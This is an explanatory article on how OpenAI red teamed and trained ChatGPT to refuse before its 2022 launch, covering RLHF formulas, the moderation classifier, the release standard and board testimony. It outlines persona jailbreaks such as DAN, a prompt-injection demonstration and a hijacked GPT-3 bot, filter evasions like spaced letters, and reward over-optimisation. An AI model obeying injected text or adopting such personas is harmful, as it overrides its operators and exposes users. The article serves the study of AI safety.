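# Red Teaming Before ChatGPT's Launch and the Public Jailbreaks After November 2022

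## What were ChatGPT, red teaming and jailbreaking in late 2022?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, released to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Before the release, staff and some outsiders had also red teamed it, meaning they deliberately tried to make it misbehave to find its faults before others did. Within a day of the release, users were sharing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusals.

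### The model behind the chatbot

ChatGPT runs on a large language model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function that takes in a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next. Strictly, it works on tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer string, repeating this until the reply is complete. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same prompt can lead to different replies.

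A developer usually trains a model of this kind in two stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's billions of weights until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model does little more than predict text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, since both occur in the text it learned from. In the second stage, called post-training or fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to give good replies, partly with example conversations and partly with a second model that grades its answers. Chatterji and colleagues note that developers typically add safety constraints at this stage too. By then, the model has learned from a great deal of text that its developer would not want it to repeat.

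OpenAI (2022) stated in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. It described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions in a prompt. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for both, which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. ChatGPT differed mainly in its dialogue format, which let users ask follow-up questions and let the model challenge a false premise or decline a request.

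OpenAI illustrated the difference by asking both models about when Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if this had happened and wrote that he had enjoyed his stay. ChatGPT answered that Columbus died in 1506, then suggested pretending that he had come and described what might have surprised him. OpenAI presented the exchange as a sign of progress in truthfulness, and it was, but it also shows how readily the model would continue a fictional scenario.

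ChatGPT combined a language model with a moderation filter and a system prompt. The filter was a separate classifier that warned about or blocked certain kinds of unsafe text, and OpenAI expected it to miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that OpenAI sends to the model with every query. Chatterji and colleagues mention that OpenAI updates both the model's weights and the system prompt from time to time. A prompt that works on ChatGPT one week may therefore fail the next.

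### Red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team defended. The practice spread to computer security, where a company hires specialists, or assigns its own, to attack its systems as a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would, and then fixes the weaknesses they find. In a bug bounty, the company publishes rules and pays outsiders who report flaws to it.

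Someone who red teams a language model mostly types requests and reads the replies, looking for output the developer would not want, such as instructions for a crime, abuse of some group of people or confident falsehoods. These failures are harder to reproduce than most software flaws. A model may refuse a request once and comply on the second attempt, whereas a faulty password check tends to let an intruder in every time. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes of phrasing and to repeated tries of the same prompt. The difficulty has lasted, and under the rules of OpenAI's much later *Safety Bug Bounty*, an attack that hijacks one of its agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) qualifies only if it works at least half of the time.

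Fixes are also less certain for language models than for ordinary software, where a programmer can often close a hole by changing the lines that caused it. Retraining a language model makes some replies less likely and others more likely, and the developer has to test it again to learn which.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, where owners "jailbreak" a handset to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. The most common early form was the persona jailbreak, in which the user asks the model to play a character not bound by the model's rules. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", became the best known of these characters.

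Prompt injection is a different attack that became public slightly earlier. By 2022, many companies had built small applications on GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, by placing their own instructions before text from outside. The model receives both as one string and cannot reliably distinguish the company's instructions from the outside text. In September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated the attack by telling GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the task and output a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September.

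Within days, outsiders took control of a Twitter bot by writing posts for it to answer, The Decoder reported. A company had built the bot on GPT-3 to reply to people's posts with cheerful remarks about remote work. In one reply, the bot repeated the instructions its owner had given it. The security firm Preamble claims to have discovered the flaw earlier. In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the firm says it reported the flaw privately on 3 May 2022. This is Preamble's own account, published only after the attack had become news.

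In a jailbreak, a user tries to get around the developer's rules and is the one who receives the forbidden text. Prompt injection is an outsider's attempt to override the instructions of whoever runs the application, and the victim may be a third person who notices nothing. Willison drew a similar distinction in a later conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk, between moderation (keeping a model from saying bad things) and security (keeping an attacker from triggering actions or leaking private data). He considered confusing the two a common mistake.

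The two overlap in practice, because telling a model to ignore earlier instructions can serve either purpose. But ChatGPT at launch could not browse the web or operate other software, so outside text reached it only if the user pasted it in. Most of users' attacks on it in the first weeks were jailbreaks.

### The launch as a research preview

OpenAI made ChatGPT free to use during what it called a research preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it in a short Twitter thread as "an early demo" and "very much a research release" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* reported that many employees not directly involved, including people who worked on safety, did not realise ChatGPT had launched (quoted in Willison, 2023). The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke among the staff, who had it printed on laptop stickers.

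The label fitted a policy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems early, learns from their use what is wrong with them, and corrects the next release. In the launch post, OpenAI said that lessons from earlier releases, GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. It conceded that the new model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". It also hoped to hear from users about "issues that we are not already aware of", and let them report bad outputs and filter errors through the interface. OpenAI thus never presented the tests before launch as complete, and a fair judgement of them has to take that into account.

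OpenAI probably had other motives too. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a note on a *New York Times* article of the same name, Willison understood from the reporting that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. He also quotes a *Forbes* report that the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn and returned to it in November, after the more specialised products it preferred had failed to catch on internally. OpenAI could have wanted both to get feedback and to be first, and neither report shows that its stated purpose was a pretext.

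OpenAI asked above all for feedback on harmful outputs that could occur "in real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning harm to people using the system in good faith, and for reports that would help it understand new risks and possible remedies. To encourage such feedback, it ran a competition. The rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) allowed entries from the morning of the launch until 31 December and offered up to twenty prizes of $500 each in API credits, worth at most $10,000 in total. OpenAI said the idea came partly from security bounties, and cited Twitter's 2021 contest on bias and work on adapting bounties to algorithmic harms.

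Three OpenAI employees were to score each entry on three equally weighted criteria: how much it helped OpenAI understand harm in non-adversarial use, whether it offered novelty or a better understanding of the system, and whether it suggested new ways of gathering feedback from more people. The score for non-adversarial harm would break ties.

A user could still enter a new jailbreak, and it might have scored well on novelty. But jailbreaks are adversarial by definition, so it would have gained little on the criterion that also broke ties. That weighting is defensible, since most people never attack a chatbot, and a harm that needs no attack could reach far more of them. But it meant that OpenAI designed its only prize scheme at launch mainly around a different kind of failure from the one users began to publicise the next day.

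### Expected and actual users

OpenAI's staff did not foresee how many people would use ChatGPT. Hao and Warzel reported, citing one employee, that some staff ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. According to OpenAI's president, ChatGPT passed one million users within five days.

Accounts of the guesses differ. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) describes a poll on the company's Slack messaging system in which most predictions fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Someone did suggest a million, and colleagues called it wildly optimistic. The accounts may describe two separate polls or the same poll remembered differently. Either way, the typical guess was too low by a factor of ten or more.

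According to The Stack's *Could OpenAI's new ChatGPT displace Google?*, people trying ChatGPT got internal server errors, and Altman said on 1 December that there was "a lot more demand for ChatGPT than we expected".

The most commonly repeated figure for ChatGPT's use in early 2023, 100 million monthly active users in January, is an estimate by analysts at the investment bank UBS. Hu (2023) reported it for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, along with their estimate of about 13 million unique visitors on an average day, more than double the December level. The same analysts put the number of monthly active users at 57 million by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). UBS made these estimates from outside OpenAI, drawing on traffic data from the firm Similarweb.

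Two people with knowledge of the figures told the *New York Times* that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its debut and roughly five million visits a day. Willison found this much lower number more believable than the UBS estimate, because Similarweb infers traffic partly from browser extensions. His objection seems good, although the sources for the lower figure were anonymous. The safest conclusion is that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users by the end of January 2023 and may have had 100 million. Even 30 million users would be 300 times the highest bet.

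ChatGPT had many early users, but they were not representative of the public. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of active users in the first few months had typically masculine first names, a share that fell to 48 per cent by June 2025.

### Timeline, January 2022 to March 2023

- **January 2022:** OpenAI presents InstructGPT.
- **Early 2022:** The GPT-3.5 model from which OpenAI later makes ChatGPT finishes training.
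- **3 May 2022:** Preamble, by its own account, privately reports the flaw later named prompt injection.
- **12 September 2022:** Simon Willison names prompt injection, a day after Riley Goodside's demonstration.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview and opens the feedback contest.
- **1 December 2022:** Altman remarks on the unexpected demand. Users are already sharing jailbreaks.
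- **Early December 2022:** ChatGPT passes one million users, within five days of its release.
- **31 December 2022:** The feedback contest closes to entries.
- **January 2023:** OpenAI's judging period for the contest runs to the end of the month. Estimates of the number of users range from 30 million to 100 million.
- **Early February 2023:** OpenAI announces a subscription at $20 a month, at first for users in the United States.
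- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5.

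## How was ChatGPT trained to refuse harmful requests?

OpenAI taught ChatGPT to refuse mainly through human ratings of its answers. Trainers wrote example conversations and ranked the model's replies, and OpenAI then trained the model to produce replies like those ranked highly. A separate moderation filter checked text for sexual, hateful and violent content, among other things. OpenAI described this method in its launch post but gave almost no figures, so much of the detail comes from its paper on InstructGPT, an earlier sibling model.

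### The three training steps

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could draw on a model's suggestions for the replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and trained a GPT-3.5 model on the result. The model learns by imitation, so if a trainer playing the assistant declines a request, the model becomes more likely to decline similar requests.

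The second step produced a reward model, which takes a conversation and a possible reply and returns a numerical score. To collect its training data, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, and sampled several alternatives to it. Trainers ranked the alternatives by quality, and the reward model learned to predict their rankings.

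In the third step, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The chatbot writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. PPO also limits how much any one update can change the chatbot. The reward model replaces the trainers in this step because the process needs so many scores (about 256,000 for InstructGPT). OpenAI ran several rounds of this process.

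### The ranking loss and the training objective

OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the formulas for InstructGPT. They trained the reward model to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = E_D\Big[-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+}) - r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

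Here *L* is the loss, *x* is a prompt, *y⁺* is the reply a labeller preferred and *y⁻* is the reply the labeller ranked lower. *D* is the set of all such comparisons, and *E* is an average over *D*. The reward model, whose weights are *θ*, gives a reply *y* to prompt *x* the score *r_θ(x, y)*. A labeller ranked four to nine replies for each prompt, which form 6 to 36 pairs, and the average gives each prompt the same weight regardless of how many pairs it has. The function *σ* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with *σ*(0) equal to one half.

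Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and a labeller prefers a refusal to an answer that complies. If the reward model scores the refusal 1.5 and the other answer 0.5, the difference is 1, and *σ*(1) is about 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer the refusal, and the loss for this pair is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the refusal's score relative to the other answer's.

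In the third step, the developer adjusts the chatbot to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The average now runs over prompts and the replies that the chatbot itself writes to them. *φ* stands for the chatbot's weights. The top of the fraction is the probability that the chatbot in training assigns to reply *y*, and the bottom is the probability it assigned to *y* after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. The logarithm is zero if the probability hasn't changed, and it grows as the reply becomes more likely. *β* sets the weight of this penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

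To continue the example, suppose training has made each of the refusal's 40 tokens 1.5 times as likely as before. The logarithm is then 40 times 0.405, or about 16.2, and the penalty is 0.32. If the compliant answer is still as likely as before, its net score is 0.5, well below the refusal's 1.18. If training had instead made each token four times as likely, the penalty would be 1.11 and the refusal's net score would drop to 0.39.

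The penalty exists because the reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they had learned from 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6 per cent of the time. A chatbot trained only to maximise such a score will find replies that score well but that people would not rate highly. Human ratings of the chatbot were worse both when the researchers removed the penalty and when they made it a hundred times stronger. The final InstructGPT models also had a third term in their training objective, which rewarded them for predicting ordinary text well, because reinforcement learning had made them worse at some standard language tasks.

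Neither formula includes a term for harm. A refusal gets a high score only if labellers ranked refusals above the alternatives for similar prompts. For a prompt unlike any they saw, the score is an extrapolation, which helps explain why role-play got past the training.

### What the InstructGPT paper recorded

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose people partly for their skill at recognising sensitive text and replying to sensitive prompts. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, most came from the United States or Asia, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups at 22 per cent each. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. When two people labelled the same item, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

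The datasets were small by the standards of language models. Supervised fine-tuning used 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 of them written by contractors. The reward model used 33,207 prompts, mostly from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, and PPO used 31,144, all from customers. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English. Most of the prompts were ordinary requests. Contractors marked about 7 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, and under 1 per cent of those for supervised fine-tuning.

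OpenAI also told the contractors to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data. For the final evaluations it put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying these were "what we really care about". The researchers explained that whether a reply is harmful depends on its use (a company might want abusive text to train a filter, for example) and that they had left the harder design decisions to future work. They were already exploring refusals. They expected different applications to need different refusals, and worried that a model might over-generalise and refuse innocent requests.

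Their toxicity tests show the effects of this choice. The researchers gave each model the openings of 5,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and had it write the rest. They tested the models under three conditions: no added instruction; an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased; and an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. Perspective API, a tool that scores how rude or abusive a text is, rated the results from 0 to 1. The averages for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, were as follows.

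| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as toxic when given no instruction about tone, and much more toxic when told to be offensive. The gap under the offensive instruction was even wider between the middle-sized models, with 6 billion parameters, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 for toxicity and GPT-3 scored 0.261. Human raters confirmed the results for the respectful instruction and for no instruction.

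Reinforcement learning seems to account for the rise. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the largest model scored 0.256 under the offensive instruction, lower than GPT-3. Only the versions that OpenAI had also trained with PPO scored about 0.4. Labellers had rewarded the model for doing what users asked, and it became better at this whether or not the request was decent.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that perhaps the greatest limitation of their InstructGPT models was that in most cases they followed the user's instructions even if that could lead to real-world harm. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks how to shoplift. GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, as a pure text predictor might, while InstructGPT gave advice. The researchers also warned that better instruction-following makes a model easier to misuse. Among other remedies, they suggested having labellers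 search for a model's worst behaviour and add what they found to the training data.

All of this was public in March 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT launched. It showed that the method makes a model more obedient in general, and that any refusals would have to work against that tendency. The warning concerned a model that had not yet learned to refuse, so it does not show that ChatGPT's refusals would fail.

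### Where the refusals came from

By November 2022, OpenAI had a model that declined many harmful requests. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who built it for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in *MIT Technology Review*. One of them, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" through training on human preferences.

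OpenAI seems to have intended the refusals and taught them to the model through people's judgements, without programming a set of forbidden requests, so "automatically" may give the wrong impression. In the same interview, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company wanted the model to be helpful, truthful and nontoxic, to make clear that it is an AI system, and to write a refusal message when a user asks for something it is not supposed to do. Agarwal mentioned that the raters had a list of criteria. Neither described a separate stage of training for refusals.

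ChatGPT often began its refusals and caveats with "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Leike said nobody had explicitly put that line in. It emerged during training, and the human raters ranked it highly. Agarwal added that the raters had begun to prefer things they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you are not. The reward model presumably learned this preference, and PPO then amplified it. In the launch post, OpenAI listed wordiness and overuse of the phrase as faults, and blamed biases in the training data and over-optimisation.

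Training on the raters' preferences thus gave the model habits that OpenAI had not asked for, some of them useful. The same process could have taught it how to word a good refusal more thoroughly than why to refuse. This can't be checked from the interview, because neither Agarwal nor Leike said how many harmful requests the raters saw or how varied they were.

OpenAI could not simply reward refusals more heavily because, as its launch post acknowledged, training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly. Ouyang and colleagues had feared a similar over-generalisation. A chatbot that refused every request mentioning a weapon would turn away historians and novelists with legitimate questions, so raters had to teach it case by case which requests to refuse.

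### The moderation filter

In addition to the chatbot's own refusals, OpenAI used a moderation filter, its Moderation API, which scores text for undesired content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind this service.

"A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World" describes a moderation model that OpenAI built from a small GPT model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with eight outputs, one for each category of content. Five categories are broad, covering sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover severe cases: sexual content involving minors, hateful content that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The harassment category was not yet available in OpenAI's public moderation service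 when the paper came out.

The main difficulty was that such content is rare. Only 0.04 per cent of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent hateful threats, so labellers reading at random would have found very few examples. The researchers instead used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps to select what people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of customers' text, and the researchers sent labellers three kinds of passage: some chosen at random, some that had scored high in a category, and some that it had classified with the least certainty. About 40 per cent of the passages chosen this way were undesired in some respect, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample.

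Where this still yielded too few examples, they had GPT-3 write more, such as forum posts about self-harm. They also wrote templates to correct particular errors. An early version of the classifier labeled the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence, because its training data so often included abusive text about certain groups. They added 69,000 templated examples that applied the same insults to groups of people and to harmless objects, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

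For some categories, real traffic was more useful than any of these substitutes. The researchers scored the classifier from 0 to 1, where a high score meant that it found most of the undesired text and flagged little else. In one experiment, a version trained on public and templated data scored 0.09 for self-harm on OpenAI's own traffic. After the researchers added 60,000 labelled samples of that traffic to the training data, it scored 0.62.

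On a test set of public text, the finished classifier scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.81 for self-harm, 0.80 for hateful content and 0.74 for violence. It scored lowest on harassment and extremely graphic violence, at about 0.6 each. Perspective API scored 0.69 for hateful content and 0.52 for violence on the same texts. This comparison favors OpenAI's classifier because the test set used OpenAI's definitions. On a dataset from Jigsaw, which makes Perspective API, Perspective did better in four of five categories.

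A filter of this kind only scores text, so a user cannot get it to play a character, as they might with the chatbot to avoid a refusal. The filter can check the chatbot's output as well as the user's request, so it may catch a harmful reply even when the request seemed harmless. OpenAI can also retrain it without changing the chatbot.

The classifier covered only part of what ChatGPT was supposed to refuse. It had no categories for malicious code or advice on theft or fraud, so a reply explaining how to shoplift could have passed. It also did not account for a text's purpose. Markov and colleagues noted that a death threat counts as violence under their definitions even though it may be acceptable in fiction. If OpenAI had set the filter to block all such text, it would have blocked a lot of acceptable fiction too.

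The researchers had themselves also found that the classifier handled typing errors and deliberate disguises badly, such as spaces between the letters of a word. Only about 5 per cent of its training data was not in English, and they had not rigorously tested it on other languages. OpenAI's staff red teamed each new version before releasing it and discovered, among other things, that a hash sign raised the score for hate, probably because so many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The researchers called this red teaming effective but said it would not scale, and they planned to build a more efficient system.

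### What OpenAI left out of the launch post

OpenAI did not say in the launch post how many trainers worked on ChatGPT, how many conversations they wrote or how many rankings they made. Leike's description of "a large group of people" gives no number either. The post does not include the instructions to the raters, the kinds of request the model was supposed to refuse, or the share of training examples that contained a refusal. OpenAI claimed "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" from RLHF but gave no measurements. It did not explain how high a score had to be before the filter warned a user or blocked text.

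The figures for InstructGPT cannot fill these gaps, because Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, whereas OpenAI built ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 and added new dialogues. Heaven describes InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5, which does not match the paper, but OpenAI may have been using the name for a later model by then. The instruction to put helpfulness first must also have changed, since ChatGPT refused requests that InstructGPT would have answered, but OpenAI did not describe the new instruction in the post.

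Without this information, outsiders could not tell why a particular refusal failed. The trainers might have included few examples of that kind of request, in which case more would probably have helped. Or the model might have failed to generalise from many examples, and adding more might have made little difference.

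## What testing did OpenAI do before the launch?

OpenAI's staff and some outside groups red-teamed ChatGPT before its release, apparently doing much of that work in the last two weeks. A small group of trusted users also tried earlier versions for a few months. OpenAI compared the model with others already in public use, judged it slightly more factual and slightly safer, and released it. OpenAI has published almost nothing about what the testers did or found, so most of what is known comes from later interviews with ChatGPT's builders.

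### The tests and the testers

Four of the builders gave the fullest account in an interview with Heaven about three months after the launch. Leike said that OpenAI did some additional red teaming in which "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". Outside groups did similar testing, and trusted users gave feedback through an early-access programme. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that the company had been beta-testing earlier versions for a few months and that the testers liked the product. Otherwise the team prepared as it had for previous releases, because it thought the standard it had set for those models was high enough.

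The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the team shared its prototype with about 50 friends and family members. Nick Turley, the head of product, emailed each of them daily to check in. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, recalled that about 10 per cent of the group, or about five people, used the chatbot every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

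It isn't clear whether these 50 people were Schulman's beta testers, Leike's trusted users or both. OpenAI seems to have learned from them mainly whether people would want a chatbot. Fedus told Heaven that the private beta had made the team confident people might enjoy it. A friend of the staff who uses a chatbot for work has little reason to try to make it explain how to commit a crime, and neither account mentions that OpenAI asked anyone in this group to try.

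The red teamers looked for such failures and found some. Sandhini Agarwal said the model "generated certain unwanted outputs", all of which GPT-3.5 also generated. She did not describe them. Leike said OpenAI had known before the release that jailbreaking was possible.

OpenAI was capable of a larger testing effort. It had shared GPT-4 with at least one outside company by August 2022, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*. Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reports that 50 academics and experts tested GPT-4 over six months.

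### Two weeks in November

The Verge reports that Schulman made the final decision to launch ChatGPT about two weeks before its release on November 30. Some colleagues had wanted to wait for something more polished, and it would also have made sense to build the chatbot on GPT-4, which was already in development. But Schulman and Altman thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

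The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. Researcher Christina Kim recalled that much of the system had been built by then but had not been tested for security vulnerabilities, so the team focused heavily on red teaming. If the sprint began on 16 November, it included ten weekdays, counting Thanksgiving and the day after.

Kim's recollection is compatible with Schulman's months of beta testing, since the beta testers mostly used the chatbot rather than attacking it. OpenAI's decision to shelve the chatbot for part of that autumn may also explain the late start, since a company has little reason to attack a product it does not plan to release.

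OpenAI had spent longer than the two-week sprint training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, and its moderation filter already existed. But the sprint seems to have been the main opportunity to test the finished system against someone determined to misuse it, and to fix what failed. Retraining and retesting a language model takes time, so OpenAI probably had to accept a fault found in the second week or leave it to the filter.

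OpenAI also prepared for a minor release. Turley said he would not have wanted to ship ChatGPT just before a holiday if he had known how big it would be. He had expected to release it, go home and look at the lessons afterwards. The short schedule is easier to defend given what the team knew at the time, but the team had chosen to offer the chatbot free to anyone and so could not control how many people used it.

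Leike's "everybody" is in some tension with Hao and Warzel's report in *The Atlantic* that some safety staff were unaware of the launch. Staff could have tested the model without knowing its release date, or Leike may have been speaking loosely and far fewer people took part. Neither source is strong enough to disprove the other. Hao and Warzel had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Hao's conversation with Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*, while Leike was describing his own company's work a few months after it happened.

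### The standard for release

OpenAI compared ChatGPT with models people could already use. Schulman told Heaven that InstructGPT and other language models were already available, so if ChatGPT beat them on factuality and other safety issues, "it should be good to go". Before the launch, the team ran what he called "limited evaluations", in which ChatGPT seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than the other models. Agarwal similarly thought that GPT-3.5, which was already available, was safe enough, and the red teamers had found nothing in ChatGPT's behavior that GPT-3.5 did not also do.

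Factuality was the team's biggest concern, because the model tended to make things up. Meta had just taken its chatbot Galactica offline after it generated false research. But developers test factuality mostly by asking honest questions and checking the answers, so they learn very little from a good result about whether a user can talk the model out of a refusal.

A relative standard is defensible. If anyone can already get a harmful answer from an existing model, a new model that gives the same answer slightly less often adds little danger. Holding it back would leave the old model available and might leave people with the worse of the two. Developers could already use models of the GPT-3.5 family through OpenAI's website, and Leike said that the same basic models had been there for almost a year. By this reasoning, OpenAI only had to show that ChatGPT was no worse than those models.

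The standard is flawed because it treats the older model's faults as acceptable. Agarwal's unwanted outputs did not count against the release because they were not new. The standard also set a low bar for refusing harmful instructions, which matters for jailbreaks, because Ouyang and colleagues had already said that InstructGPT would follow such instructions in most cases. A model could improve on that a good deal and still comply with many requests that its developer wanted it to refuse. If a company uses each new model as the baseline for the next, a fault can survive several releases without anyone deciding that it is tolerable.

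Whether a model seems safer also depends on the prompts used to test it. If the toxicity tests of InstructGPT had used only polite requests, it would have looked better than GPT-3, and the results would not have shown how it behaved when told to be offensive. Schulman did not say which prompts OpenAI's limited evaluations used. If few of those prompts were attacks, ChatGPT could have passed comfortably and still been easy to jailbreak.

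### From developers to the public

The comparison left out the size of the audience, which can be put in a simple formula:

$$H = N \times q \times p$$

*H* is the number of harmful replies in a week, *N* is the number of requests, *q* is the share of requests that seek something harmful, and *p* is the probability that the model complies with such a request. OpenAI's standard concerned *p*. Suppose an older model complies with 4 per cent of harmful requests and receives 10,000 of them a week from developers and their customers. It produces 400 harmful replies. A new model that complies only 2 per cent of the time is twice as safe by this measure, but if the public sends it a million harmful requests a week, it produces 20,000. (These numbers are invented, and some of the million would have gone to the older model anyway.)

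The public can also change *p*, because *p* is an average over the ways people ask. A large group of curious users will ask in ways that developers building a product have no reason to try, so a figure measured on one group's requests may be wrong for another's.

OpenAI had reason to know that access would change, because it had built ChatGPT to be easier to use. Schulman said the model's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ much from those of its predecessors, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Heaven notes that OpenAI had not pitched any of the earlier versions to the public. The argument that ChatGPT added no new risk works for the model's abilities, but it is much weaker for the number of people who could now use them.

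Agarwal came close to conceding this in the same interview. She said that ChatGPT's popularity had made a lot of issues the team already knew about "bubble up and become critical". Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and thought OpenAI could have made better decisions when collecting its training data.

Other harms surfaced much later. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Someone who confides in a chatbot for hours is not attacking it, and comparing the chatbot with a model that developers used to build other products would be unlikely to expose that kind of harm.

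An absolute standard would have avoided some of these problems. OpenAI could have set a limit in advance on how often the model complied with certain requests, and delayed the launch if the model exceeded it. But in late 2022 there was no agreed way to set or measure such a limit. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who was on OpenAI's board at the time, later testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* summarises her point as saying there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. She also said the methods of OpenAI's safety board, an internal body that reviews models before release, had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

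### The board

Toner gave this testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Musk, a cofounder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Witnesses in the case gave sworn statements about who had known of the launch.

OpenAI was then controlled by a nonprofit whose directors were supposed to oversee it. In a video deposition played on 6 May 2026, Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She said she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Lazzaro (2024) had reported a similar account from her, along with her claim that Altman gave the board misleading information about the company's safety standards.

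Two other former directors supported her account of the launch. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to release ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about a release on that scale without any communication, and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally.

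These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley played key roles in dismissing Altman in 2023. Musk's lawyers called Zilis, and Robertson and colleagues observed that her answers on the stand often differed slightly from those in her deposition. But all three agree that the board had no notice, and it is hard to see how they could all be mistaken about that. Without notice, the directors could not have asked for the test results or for more time. Even with it, they might well have accepted the description of a low-key research preview and asked for neither.

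The trial also produced evidence about the internal safety board, but it seems to concern later models. According to Courthouse News, McCauley said Altman had claimed that the board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT when it had reviewed only one. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Peters reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip that review. Neither statement shows that the first ChatGPT skipped a review. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was not decided on how well the company had tested its chatbot.

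### Safety staff

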